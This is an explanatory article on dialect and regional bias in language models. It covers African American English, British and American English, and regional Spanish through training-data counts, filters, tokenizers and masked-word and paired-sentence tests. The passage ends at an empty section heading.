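# Dialect and regional bias in pretrained language models

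## Varieties of a language and how a model learns them

Language models show dialect and regional bias when they treat varieties of the same language unequally. These models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict words from very large collections of text. Much of that text comes from the web, where American English is especially prominent and standard written language is far more common than dialect. Researchers have looked for the effects in many settings, including American spelling in replies to British users and unfavorable assessments of job applicants who use nonstandard grammar. Most of their evidence concerns English and Spanish.

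### Variety, standard and dialect

Linguists use the word *variety* for any form of a language that a group shares. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, define it as a population of texts, including speech, distinguished by who produced them, in what setting and when. Linguists can call Scots a variety without deciding whether it is a dialect of English or a separate language, which is partly a political question.

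Some varieties of a language are standards, which schools teach and governments write in. Non-standard varieties, commonly called dialects, have no such official status. Bavarian and African American English (AAE), the variety historically associated with African Americans, are examples. Researchers usually compare AAE with Standard American English (SAE). Yang (2026) notes in *The Dialect Tax* that governments and schools favour the standard, which gives its speakers better economic opportunities.

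Dialects without official status have grammar, though many people assume they don't. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, recognised the home language of many of its African American pupils under the name "Ebonics", and newspapers around the world ridiculed the decision. Within weeks the Linguistic Society of America (1997), in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue*, described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The linguist John Rickford, who drafted the resolution, writes in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* (1997) that all of the thousands of languages and dialects linguists have studied obey rules of grammar and pronunciation, which he gives as a founding principle of the field.

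The best-known case is the missing "is" of AAE, as in "He runnin" for "He is running". Labov (1969), in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, studied recordings of six groups of boys and adolescents in Harlem and of twenty working-class adults. The speakers often left out "is" and "are" before a noun, an adjective or a verb in "-ing". They almost never left out "was" or "were", and they said "I'm" in well over 99% of cases. At the end of a clause, as in "That's what he is", they always kept the verb. Omissions this regular are not the result of carelessness. Labov traced the pattern to contraction, concluding that AAE can drop the verb only where SAE can shorten it. For example, "That's what he" is ungrammatical in AAE, just as "That's what he's" is in SAE. Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, lists ten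 conditions under which the verb has to stay, and notes that Russian, Hungarian and Arabic omit it under broadly similar conditions.

AAE also has a "be" that SAE lacks. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. The APiCS Online *Survey chapter* on African American English gives the example "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", which is acceptable in AAE because it describes what is generally true across churches. The same sentence about one particular pool would not be acceptable, because a pool built in one place is not there habitually.

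Outsiders can misread such forms without noticing. Rickford asked 25 white and 25 African American people whether "She bin married", with stress on "bin", meant that the woman was still married. The correct answer is yes, which 23 of the African American participants gave, compared with 8 of the white participants. A model trained mostly on standard text may likewise process a dialect sentence smoothly and still get its meaning wrong.

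### Languages with several standards

A language can have more than one standard, and one standard may differ from another as much as many dialects do. English got its several standards largely through empire. British conventions took root in schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and elsewhere, as Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) recount in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, and American economic and technological power later spread American conventions. British and American English differ in vocabulary, some grammar and, most visibly, spelling, as in "colour" and "color", "organise" and "organize", or "catalogue" and "catalog". These differences are not absolute, since some formal American writing keeps "catalogue" and "dialogue".

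Spanish has more than 520 million first-language speakers and language academies in over twenty countries. The academies' association, ASALE, publishes a common grammar, the *Nueva gramática*, which all twenty-two academies approved in 2007, according to its prologue. The prologue to ASALE's shorter *Manual* describes the norm as "policéntrico" (having several centres) and rejects the idea that any one country's Spanish could serve as the model for all.

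Everyday vocabulary differs between Spanish-speaking countries. A car is a *coche* in Spain and a *carro* in many Latin American countries, while *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* are all common in Argentina, according to the expert-compiled database used in Kawasaki's *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026). To take the bus is *coger el autobús* in Spain, but in much of Latin America *coger* is a vulgar word for having sex, and people use *tomar* instead. The language-teaching company Transparent Language recommends *tomar el ómnibus* in *Vocabulary differences in Latin American Spanish* (2012). No single choice of words suits every reader, so a program that writes Spanish has to favour some readers over others.

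### How a model learns from text

Training begins with *pretraining*, a long pass over a huge collection of text during which the model repeatedly predicts a missing piece and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right piece more probable. Before the model processes any text, a program called a *tokenizer* cuts it into *tokens*, which may be words or parts of words. Developers build the tokenizer beforehand from strings that are frequent in a sample of text. In Yang's example, a tokenizer might keep "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. From the tokens, the model computes a *hidden state* at each of its layers, a long list of numbers that represents the text at that point.

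A *masked language model*, such as BERT or RoBERTa, fills a gap from the words on both sides, while the models behind today's chatbots predict the next token from the earlier ones only. In "Voy a ___ el autobús" (I am going to ___ the bus), a masked model's prediction takes *autobús* into account, so a researcher can directly compare the probabilities of *coger* and *tomar* in the gap. A next-token model's prediction depends only on "Voy a", which almost any verb could follow, so the probability of *coger* at that point reveals little about which verb is more likely with *autobús*. Researchers who work with such a model usually score the whole sentence in each version, but the score also depends on *autobús*, which is itself a regional choice and has a different probability after *coger el* than after *tomar el*.

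Pretraining pushes a model towards the proportions of words in its training text. Suppose that in some context the writers of that text used *carro* 80% of the time and *coche* 20%. If the model gives *carro* a probability of $q$ and *coche* the rest, its average loss is $-(0.8\ln q + 0.2\ln(1-q))$, which is smallest at $q = 0.8$. The model's output can be more lopsided than the text, because a program that always picks the most probable word will write *carro* every time. Earlier words can change the probabilities. For example, if the text has already mentioned Madrid, *coche* becomes more likely. A model's *default variety* is the one it writes when nothing in the prompt asks for a particular variety.

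Grieve and colleagues argue that every language model models whatever variety of language its training text represents, even if nobody has worked out which variety that is. Few developers have worked this out, because they mainly try to gather as much text as they can.

### Loss and perplexity

The penalty in the example above is the *loss*, and researchers also use it after training to measure how well a model predicts a given text. For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the loss $\ell$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in turn, and *perplexity* converts that average back to a more intuitive scale:

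$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity}(x) = e^{\ell(x)}$$

Take the AAE sentence "She be singing" and an SAE sentence with the same meaning, "She usually sings". Count each word as one token, and let the probabilities be these invented ones:

| Sentence | First word | Second word | Third word | Product | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
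| She usually sings | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.000008 | 3.91 | 50 |
| She be singing | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 4.61 | 100 |

A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among fifty equally likely words at every step. Here the AAE sentence has twice the perplexity of its SAE counterpart, entirely because of "be". The model gives "be" one-fortieth of the probability it gives "usually", and the third word, which is easier to predict in the AAE sentence, offsets only part of this difference.

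The choice of comparison matters as much as the formula. "She be singing" and "She is singing" look equivalent but differ in meaning, so comparing their losses would mix the effect of dialect with that of content. Careful studies therefore use *parallel texts*, pairs with the same meaning in two varieties, written by people or generated by rules. Averaging loss over tokens can also mislead. If the tokenizer cuts "singin'" into three pieces, the last pieces may be easy to predict from the first, lowering the average even though the word as a whole is improbable. Nayeem and Rafiei guard against this in their main comparison of British and American sentences by keeping only pairs with equal numbers of tokens. Even then, a high loss means only that the model gave the text a low probability, not that it misunderstood the text.

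Perplexity can also be used to select training data. De la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues (2022), in *BERTIN*, used it to choose text for a Spanish model and needed roughly half the usual training steps and a fifth of the data. But a rule that discards improbable text as noise would be likely to discard dialect too.

### Post-training

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by *post-training*, which is further training on much smaller and more selective data. They train the model on instructions paired with good answers and on example conversations. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, and use their choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers as the raters would. The assistant then learns to produce answers that score well. The safety part of the data consists of example dangerous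 requests paired with the responses developers want.

Each step can also affect how the model treats different varieties. The example answers are usually written in a standard variety, and if raters prefer answers that look educated to them, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on. A bias in the finished chatbot may therefore come from the web text, from the people who wrote and rated answers, or from both, and the chatbot's output alone is not enough to tell which.

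### Four things called "dialect bias"

Researchers use the phrase for at least four findings.

One form of bias is defaulting to a single variety, as when a chatbot answers a neutral question in American spelling. This affects speakers of other national standards as often as dialect speakers. Another is poorer prediction or understanding: the model gives a dialect text a higher loss than a parallel standard text, or takes "She be singing" to mean that she is singing now. A third is poorer task performance, which researchers can test by setting the same mathematics problem in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) and counting the correct answers. A fourth is prejudice against speakers, where the model attributes worse qualities to people because of how they write. Researchers call this prejudice *covert* when the writing alone triggers it and *overt* when the prompt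 names the group or the dialect. To detect covert prejudice, they use the *matched guise* experiment from social psychology, which presents the same content in two varieties and compares the judgments of the speaker.

These problems can occur separately. A model might default to the Spanish of Spain and still write good Mexican Spanish on request. It might assign a high loss to a math problem written in AAE and still solve it, because the numbers and the question are clear despite the unfamiliar grammar. A model can also understand AAE well and be prejudiced against its speakers, since it has to recognize a text as AAE to judge the writer for using it. Training on more dialect text would therefore plausibly improve prediction, but it is doubtful that it would reduce prejudice, which also depends on what the text says about the speakers. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes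 toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats weaker performance and social judgments as separate questions.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many never explained what harm the behaviour did, or to whom. They sorted the papers using an older distinction between two kinds of harm. A system does *allocational harm* when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly. It does *representational harm* when it shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm matters in its own right, even if no one loses a job over it. Their example is African American English (AAE), whose speakers already face penalties in school,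 in the search for housing and in court, where listeners misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. Software that marks AAE as offensive adds to this existing stigma.

Prejudice against speakers is clearly a representational harm, and it becomes allocational once an employer uses the model to rank applicants. Treating one variety as the default can also do representational harm by hiding other varieties. Performance gaps fit these two categories less well. Blodgett and colleagues classify them as representational, whereas *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts them in a separate category, "capability fairness", because unequal performance probably has consequences but is easier to measure than they are. Researchers had rarely checked those consequences. Of the 146 papers in the 2020 survey, 30 gave allocational harm as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure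 or reduce it.

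## Counts of varieties in training text and tokenizers

A model may handle one variety better than another because its training text contained more of it. Researchers can count how much of each variety the text contains, at least where developers publish it. Two 2026 studies each follow one contrast between varieties through several stages of building a model, one starting from the training text and the other from the tokenizer.

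Nayeem and Rafiei count American and British English forms in training data and look at how tokenizers split them. They then compare the losses that ten models assign to sentences differing only in the regional form, and classify the English that ten models write in answer to 600 questions.

Yang contrasts SAE with AAE and four other varieties, using only parallel texts. Some are AAE tweets that people rewrote in SAE. Others are SAE passages that a rule-based program converted into AAE, Appalachian English, Chicano English (associated with Mexican Americans), Indian English and Singaporean English. There are also 1,200 reasoning problems, each with an SAE and an AAE version. On these texts Yang measures token counts, losses, the adjustments each text would cause in training, reward model scores, hidden states and accuracy. Because each study keeps to one contrast throughout, it can show at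 which stages a gap appears. Neither involved training a model, so neither can show how large the gap would have been with different data.

### American and British forms

Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British words from reference works and websites. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling ("color" and "colour") and 275 are different words ("elevator" and "lift"). For each pair, they compute the American form's share of the occurrences in a corpus, so 750 uses of "color" and 250 of "colour" give a share of 75%. They then average the shares over all the pairs.

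A word list misses differences of grammar and phrasing, such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend". For these they built DiAlign, a program that compares the phrases in a text with American and British books. It takes every run of two to five words and drops those that contain names or consist only of words like "of" and "the". For each remaining phrase $g$ it looks up the frequencies $f_A(g)$ and $f_B(g)$ in the American and British parts of Google Books, and computes

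$$e(g) = \log_2\frac{f_A(g)}{f_B(g)} \times \frac{|f_A(g)-f_B(g)|}{f_A(g)+f_B(g)}$$

If the phrase contains a word from the list of pairs, the program multiplies the result by 1.5. Positive values are evidence for American English and negative values for British. A text's American score is the American share of the total evidence, with all values counted as positive. A phrase four times as common in American books as in British ones has a logarithm of 2 and a fraction of 0.6, so it adds 1.2 to the American side. A phrase 10% more common adds less than 0.01.

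DiAlign correctly classified 93% of 1,500 news passages, half from HuffPost's US news and half from the BBC's coverage of England. The labels identify only the outlet, so some of that accuracy may come from subject matter. For example, "county council" is more frequent in British books regardless of the writer's grammar.

American forms are the most common in all six pretraining corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei examined. The last column of the table gives the percentage of documents that DiAlign classed as American in a sample of 10,000 from each corpus.

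| Corpus | Kind of text | American share, spelling pairs (%) | American share, vocabulary pairs (%) | Texts classed as American (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | unpublished novels | 87 | 75 | 80 |
| Wikipedia | encyclopedia | 73 | 61 | 72 |
| C4 | web pages | 75 | 67 | 74 |
| RefinedWeb | web pages | 77 | 68 | 74 |
| RedPajama (sample) | mixed | 76 | 66 | 72 |
| Dolma (sample) | mixed | 77 | 68 | 75 |

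They also searched 21 public post-training datasets. American forms are the majority in every one and make up 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences. Their share runs from 65% in Databricks Dolly to 90% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct, and is 81% in the data on preferences, rewards and safety. The overall figure gives common words more weight than rare ones. Averaged over pairs, as in the table, the American share is 89% for spelling and 76% for vocabulary, higher than in any of the pretraining corpora. Post-training therefore seems to push a model further towards American English, though it uses far less text than pretraining.

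Counting words without their context distorts some of these figures. Some spellings listed as American are also British, such as "program" for software and Oxford University Press's "organize". The error can also favour British English. "Post" is the British word for mail, but everyone uses it for a message on a website, so Nayeem and Rafiei dropped that pair from one dataset. DiAlign has less of this problem, because a phrase counts little towards American English if it is also common in British books. DiAlign also puts American English ahead in every corpus, so the lead is unlikely to come from the word list alone.

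### What to compare the counts with

Nayeem and Rafiei test whether the American share differs from one half, and find that it does in every pretraining corpus. But one half is not an obvious target, because the right share depends on whom the text is supposed to represent, and a count can't settle that. The United States has about 340 million people and the United Kingdom about 69 million. If each country's writing counted in proportion to its population, American forms would make up 83%. Even for spelling, their share is lower than that in five of the six corpora, so by this measure British English is over-represented. If the comparison includes India, Nigeria and the other countries where schools teach British conventions, American English is over-represented instead. A company might prefer to compare its data with the people who use its product, which would give another answer.

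Spain is home to fewer than one in ten native Spanish speakers, yet its Spanish makes up about half or more of the two collections with published estimates. *Es igual pero no es lo mismo* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) cites both estimates. Muñoz-Basols and colleagues (2024) put the share at about half for the texts behind MarIA, a family of Spanish models trained on the collections of the National Library of Spain. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2024) report that most documents in CEREAL, a corpus of Spanish web text, are in the Spanish of Spain. A national library's collection can be expected to lean towards its own country, but CEREAL draws on a general web crawl, so its lean suggests that Spain is over-represented in Spanish web text more widely. BERTIN, which was also trained on a web crawl, gives higher probabilities to some words from Spain than to their Latin American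 equivalents.

AAE is very rare in the pretraining corpora that have been checked for it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find documents whose most likely label was AAE in a dozen mostly English corpora. The share was highest, at 0.18%, in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. It was 0.007% in the original RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages. African Americans make up about 13% of the US population. Not all of them speak AAE, and the English-language web has writers from many other countries, but no reasonable adjustment for these two facts would close the gap.

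The true share may be lower still. Three native speakers of AAE read a sample of the texts the classifier had picked out of C4. They found recognisable AAE features in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated more than 90% likely. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or names of hip hop artists. But the classifier also misses AAE that appears as a few lines of dialogue in a document otherwise in standard English.

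Some of the AAE that Deas and colleagues found was song lyrics, and some came from the social media accounts of companies imitating AAE. They report that more than a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to reproduce, though agreement among annotators was low. A model can learn something about AAE from such text, but not necessarily how AAE speakers talk.

A skew in the data also does not prove that the data caused a skew in the model. Most of the models that Nayeem and Rafiei test come from companies that do not publish their training text, so the public corpora are only stand-ins for it. American forms also have an advantage in pretraining data, post-training data and most tokenizers, and any of the three could produce an American default. Separating their effects would require retraining a model on rebalanced text, or with a different tokenizer, while keeping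 everything else fixed. Nayeem and Rafiei describe this as the natural next step.

### Filters

Developers discard much of the web text they collect because a lot of it is repeated boilerplate, computer code, spam and pornography. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from a random sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Archive pages that resembled the chosen sources counted as high quality. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you"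 lowered the score by about 5 points. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sites or literary prizes.

Oldenhof and colleagues cite this study as showing that filters disproportionately reject text in non-standard varieties, but Gururangan and colleagues did not go that far. Their data recorded each school's location, not the dialect its pupils used, and school newspapers probably contain little dialect because teachers often help to shape them.

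Deas and colleagues tested the claim directly by applying 16 filters to AAE and SAE texts. Most of the filters were more likely to keep the SAE texts, particularly when the texts came from social media or song lyrics. The researchers also counted AAE in two versions of C4, one of which excludes every page containing a word from a list of banned terms. By their counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classed as AAE. The missing "is" of "He runnin" was the AAE feature they detected most often before filtering, but it was much less common afterward. A model trained on the filtered version would learn from less AAE, and from a less typical sample of it.

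Recent corpora often pass through several filters in turn. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public domain and openly licensed text, used a language identifier to discard pages that are not in English. It ran a quality classifier over the web pages, with a very low threshold to remove only the noisiest. It also removed documents made up of words that are very rare in a large reference corpus, to catch badly scanned pages.

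Each step could remove dialect along with the noise. A language identifier may not recognise a dialect as English. Nayeem and Rafiei list language identification among the tasks on which researchers have found that software does worse on AAE. The test for scanning errors checks each word separately, so "She be singing" would pass because all three words are common. Respellings such as "runnin" or "finna" (about to) are rarer and could count against a page as misprints do. These risks are inferred from how the filters work, and nobody has measured the losses in this corpus.

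For BERTIN, de la Rosa and colleagues used perplexity in place of a quality classifier. They used a small, fast model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia to compute the perplexity $pp(W)$ of each web document $W$. They then reduced 416 million documents to about 50 million by keeping each one with probability

$$p(W) = \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{pp(W)-\tilde{X}}{\tilde{X}}\right)^2\right)$$

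Here $\tilde{X}$ is the median perplexity, $\alpha$ sets how many documents are kept, and $\beta$ sets how far a document's perplexity can be from the median. The formula favours documents near the median over those closest to Wikipedia, because very low perplexity often means a short, repetitive page. With $\beta = 1$, a value chosen for illustration, a document with twice the median perplexity would be kept 37% as often as one at the median, and a document with four times the median about 0.01% as often. A page of dialect can easily have perplexity that high because it differs from Wikipedia's prose.

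De la Rosa and colleagues warn that their scores may still favour expressions "too close to writing style of Wikipedia articles", and that the sample may not properly represent informal language such as that of social media. The benefit of selecting documents is also less certain than it looks. After 230,000 of the 250,000 training steps, when the models had trained only on short passages, the one trained on the selected documents filled 66.1% of blanks correctly, against 65.2% for one trained on a random sample. The gap became much larger only when training moved to longer passages, and at that point the researchers treated the two models differently.

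Developers may not need to filter so strictly. De la Rosa and colleagues mention that when Wenzek and colleagues (2019) divided web text into three equal parts by perplexity, the part least like Wikipedia gave slightly better results. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared standard filters with looser ones and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. If so, developers of large English models could keep more dialect with little loss in model performance.

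Languages with less text may face a trade-off between benchmark performance and dialect coverage. In the German experiments in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), repeated training on a small, strictly filtered dataset consistently beat a single pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. A developer who followed this approach would get a German model that scores better on the usual benchmarks but was very possibly trained on less Bavarian.

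### Tokenizers

The mix of varieties in the training text also affects the tokenizer, since its vocabulary consists of strings that were frequent in a sample. Researchers measure how finely it splits a text by *fertility*, the number of tokens divided by the number of words. A word stored whole has a fertility of 1, and a word split into three tokens has a fertility of 3.

Nayeem and Rafiei measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word, for their word pairs with nine tokenizers. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 2.73 tokens for an American spelling and 2.86 for a British one. Where the two varieties use different words, it uses 2.27 for the American word and 2.64 for the British. Across all nine tokenizers, British vocabulary takes 13% to 19% more tokens than American. British spellings take 3% to 5% more, except with the tokenizer of Velvet, an Italian model, where the difference is not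 significant. These gaps apply only to words that differ between the two standards, which are a small part of any text. British spellings also tend to have more letters, as in "colour" and "travelled", so they might need more tokens even if both forms were equally common.

Developers often reuse existing tokenizers, so a skew can pass from one model to another. StableLM-2 comes from a British developer, but its tokenizer splits all the American and British forms the same way GPT-4's does. The two share 100,256 basic tokens with the same IDs. Llama 3.3's tokenizer also extends an American one and agrees with GPT-4's on 99% of the forms. The country where a company builds its model is therefore weak evidence of which English its tokenizer suits best.

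Yang compared SAE and AAE with seven tokenizers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's. On the tweets, the AAE version needed on average seven more tokens per hundred words than the SAE rewrite, so it costs slightly more for users who pay by the token. The gap may have narrowed slightly in newer tokenizers, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Among the passages converted by rule, the versions in AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English usually took more tokens than the SAE original, while those in Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. The ranking was the same with all seven tokenizers. A passage's token count depends on how many words it has as well as on how the tokenizer splits them. Singaporean English can omit "is" and "the", so a conversion rule that deletes them shortens the text, which probably explains much of the difference. Passages written by people in Singapore might not be shorter.

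Yang points out that the ranking loosely follows income in the United States, where AAE and Chicano speakers earn less than the median household and Indian Americans earn more. The comparison covers only five varieties and uses texts generated by a program, so it is weak evidence of any connection between income and tokenizers.

A lower token count does not mean that a variety is easier for a model. The models Yang tested predicted the Indian and Singaporean passages less well than the AAE ones, even though the Indian and Singaporean passages were shorter. When Yang made models process AAE one character at a time, instead of splitting it into word pieces as usual, the accuracy gap between SAE and AAE did not consistently shrink.

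## Tests of word probability: filling blanks and scoring sentences

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its training text, so a collection that leans towards one variety should shift the model's predictions towards that variety. Researchers can test this directly in a masked language model by hiding a word that differs between countries and seeing which variant the model ranks highest. In any model, they can compare losses, either on pairs of sentences that differ only in variety or on large collections of posts from different places and groups.

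### Five blanks in a Spanish model

In 2022 de la Rosa and colleagues tried the masked-word test on BERTIN, a model they had trained on Spanish web pages. BERTIN is very small by current standards, so its answers are weak evidence about today's chatbots, but the test is a clear example of the method. The researchers wrote five sentences with a blank and listed the five words the model rated most probable for each.

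| Sentence | Five most probable words, in order |
|---|---|
| Mi ___ es un Hyundai Accent (My ___ is a Hyundai Accent) | coche (car), carro (car), vehículo (vehicle), moto (motorbike), padre (father) |
| Llego tarde, tengo que ___ el autobús (I'm late, I have to ___ the bus) | coger (take), tomar (take), evitar (avoid), abandonar (abandon), utilizar (use) |
| Para llegar a mi casa, tengo que ___ mi coche (To get home, I have to ___ my car) | conducir (drive), alquilar (rent), llevar (take along), coger (take), aparcar (park) |
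| The same, with "mi carro" | llevar, comprar (buy), tener (have), cargar (load), conducir |
| The same, with "mi auto" | llevar, tener, conducir, coger, cargar |

BERTIN, a Spanish language model, ranks *coche* above *carro* as the word for "car", and *auto* is not among the listed predictions. For taking a bus, it ranks *coger* above other verbs, although *coger* has an obscene meaning in much of Latin America.

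The last three sentences differ only in the word for "car". *Conducir*, the verb for driving in Spain, ranks first with *coche*, third with *auto* and fifth with *carro*. *Manejar*, the usual verb in Latin America, is in none of the lists. De la Rosa and colleagues take the lower ranks of *conducir* as a sign that the model has "at least some basic understanding" of regional differences. That may be right, but if BERTIN associated *carro* with Latin American Spanish, *manejar* should have become more probable with that word, and the lists don't show that it did. *Conducir* may also rank lower with *carro* because a *carro* in Spain is a cart, which people buy and load. The model's answers with *auto* are stranger, since *coger mi auto* joins a noun common in Argentina to a verb that is vulgar there.

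### Turning the answers into a measure

A ranking shows which word came first but not by how much. To measure the preference, a researcher can divide the probability of one variant by that of the other and take the logarithm. For a sentence $c$ with a blank in it,

$$r(c) = \ln\frac{p(\text{variant from Spain} \mid c)}{p(\text{Latin American variant} \mid c)}$$

The result is zero when both variants are equally probable, positive when the one from Spain is more probable, and negative when the other is. It is 0.69 when the variant from Spain is twice as probable as the other and −0.69 when it is half as probable, so opposite results cancel out in an average. Unrelated candidates such as *padre* lower the probability of both variants but don't change the ratio between them. De la Rosa and colleagues published only the rankings, so the probabilities below are invented.

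| Blank | Variant from Spain | Latin American variant | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi ___ es un Hyundai Accent | coche, 0.40 | carro, 0.10 | 4 | 1.39 |
| tengo que ___ el autobús | coger, 0.30 | tomar, 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| tengo que ___ mi coche | conducir, 0.30 | manejar, 0.01 | 30 | 3.40 |
| tengo que ___ mi carro | conducir, 0.02 | manejar, 0.01 | 2 | 0.69 |

The average log ratio is 1.47, so this imaginary model typically gives the variant from Spain about 4.4 times the probability of its rival. In the last two rows, the log ratio falls by 2.71 when *carro* replaces *coche*, so the preference for *conducir* is fifteen times weaker. The model adapts a great deal to its context but still prefers the verb from Spain. A list of the top five words cannot separate the adaptation from the remaining preference.

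Rankings are also biased against a region that has several words for the same thing. Suppose a model gives *coche*, the usual word for "car" in Spain, a probability of 40%, *carro* 35% and *auto* 25%. *Coche* ranks first, although the two Latin American words total 60%. A researcher can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the Latin American variants before comparing them with *coche*, but must then decide which words to include, and *coche* is also common in Argentina.

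Other limits are harder to repair. Five sentences about cars and buses are a small sample, and de la Rosa and colleagues call their own analysis quick and shallow. A masked model fills each blank with a single token, so any word that its tokenizer splits into pieces can't appear in the list, however probable the whole word is. A word's absence is therefore weak evidence that the model gives it a low probability. None of the sentences names a country or a speaker, so the test can show which words the model favors by default, but not whether those words are mistakes or whether the default is unfair to anyone.

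### Other masked-word tests

One way to deal with the missing country is to train a separate model for each country. *Regionalized models for Spanish language variations based on Twitter* (2021) presents BILMA, a set of small masked models trained on tweets from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Spain, Uruguay, Venezuela and the United States. The researchers gave all eight models the same sentences. For "me gusta tomar ___ en la mañana" (I like to drink ___ in the morning), the models for Argentina and Uruguay ranked *mates* (the herbal drink) first, while those for Mexico, Spain, Venezuela and the United States ranked *café* first. For a sentence about what had gone up in price, the Argentine model's ten guesses included *auto* (car) and *colectivo* (bus), while those of the model for Spain included *coche* (car) and *móvil* (mobile phone). The Mexican model gave *celular* for the phone.

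Some of the differences reflect what people eat and drink rather than dialect. The researchers distinguish *celular* and *móvil*, two names for one thing, from *tacos* and *asado*, which are different foods. *Mates* belongs with the foods because it reflects what people drink, not what they call it. *Tomar* is a less obvious case. It means "take" as well as "drink", and the Colombian model's first guess for the morning sentence is *fotos*. The model for Spain does not guess *fotos*, probably because people there usually say *hacer* or *sacar* for taking photos, so a blank about breakfast seems to have picked up a regional difference in verbs by accident. Many of the other guesses are noise, as one would expect from models with only two layers.

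Another kind of test uses text whose author has already chosen a regional form. *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models* (2022) takes this approach with Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian, where speakers in the west mostly say *lijepo* (nice) and those in the south-east *lepo*. The test hides the regional word in a real post and checks which form the model fills in. Because the rest of the post may contain clues to where its author lives, each prediction can be marked right or wrong, unlike BERTIN's answers.

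Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, tested which groups of people models' guesses match when both fill in the same blanks. They hid one word in each of 100 sentences from the European Parliament, using the same sentences in English, Spanish, German and French, and collected answers from 60 people per language. Half were native speakers, and half were women. In German, XLM-R's first guess matched an answer from native-speaking women 24% of the time, but one from non-native women only 13% of the time. In Spanish, the match rate was between 13% and 15% for all four groups.

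The Spanish result does not mean that the models treat varieties of Spanish equally. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard asked participants for their nationality and country of birth, but compared them only by gender and first language. Their sentences also come from a European institution, so they are unlikely to contain Latin American vocabulary. The method would suit a regional comparison well, because it compares the model with what people in each country write, so researchers would not need to decide beforehand which word belongs to which country. Recent work on regional vocabulary has used a different method. Kawasaki, for example, questions chat models directly about words in 21 countries.

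### British and American spelling in paired sentences

To test models that predict only the next token, Nayeem and Rafiei put the British and American words they had collected into short sentences such as "The word is colour" and "The word is color". Their strictest comparison uses only spelling variants of the same word, and only pairs whose two sentences have the same number of tokens. This left between 1,008 and 2,350 pairs per model, depending on the tokenizer. They tested ten models, one from before post-training and one from after it in each of five families (Gemma, Ministral, Llama, StableLM and Falcon3).

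Each of the ten models had a higher loss on the British version in nearly every sentence pair (100.0% after rounding). The average gap ranges from 0.19 to 0.42 *nats* per token, where a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms.

These numbers look small because the loss is averaged over the whole sentence, but only one word differs. In a six-token sentence, a gap of 0.19 per token adds up to 1.14, so the American version is $e^{1.14}$, or about 3.1, times as probable as the British one. The largest gap among models that had not yet gone through post-training is 0.30, which makes the American version about six times as probable. A model that exactly reproduced the proportions in its training text would show preferences of this size if the American spelling made up roughly 75% to 86% of cases. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American spellings made up 73% to 87% of cases in the public corpora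 they counted. This agreement suggests that pretraining largely copies the skew of the text and need not exaggerate it. The comparison is rough, because it assumes a sentence length and the corpora may differ from the models' own training text.

The test sentences, such as "The word is colour", deliberately mention a word without using it and give no sign of whether the writer is British or American. The test therefore measures which spelling a model rates as more likely when it has no other clues. In a long article that already contains "centre" and "organise", the same model may well give "colour" a higher probability, just as BERTIN did for *conducir* after *coche*. Nayeem and Rafiei also wrote more natural sentences for 18 pairs of different words, such as "She rented a small apartment near the station" with "flat" as the British version, but kept these apart from their main result. The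 evidence that models give British English a lower probability is strong for spelling but much weaker for vocabulary.

### AAE and SAE in paired texts

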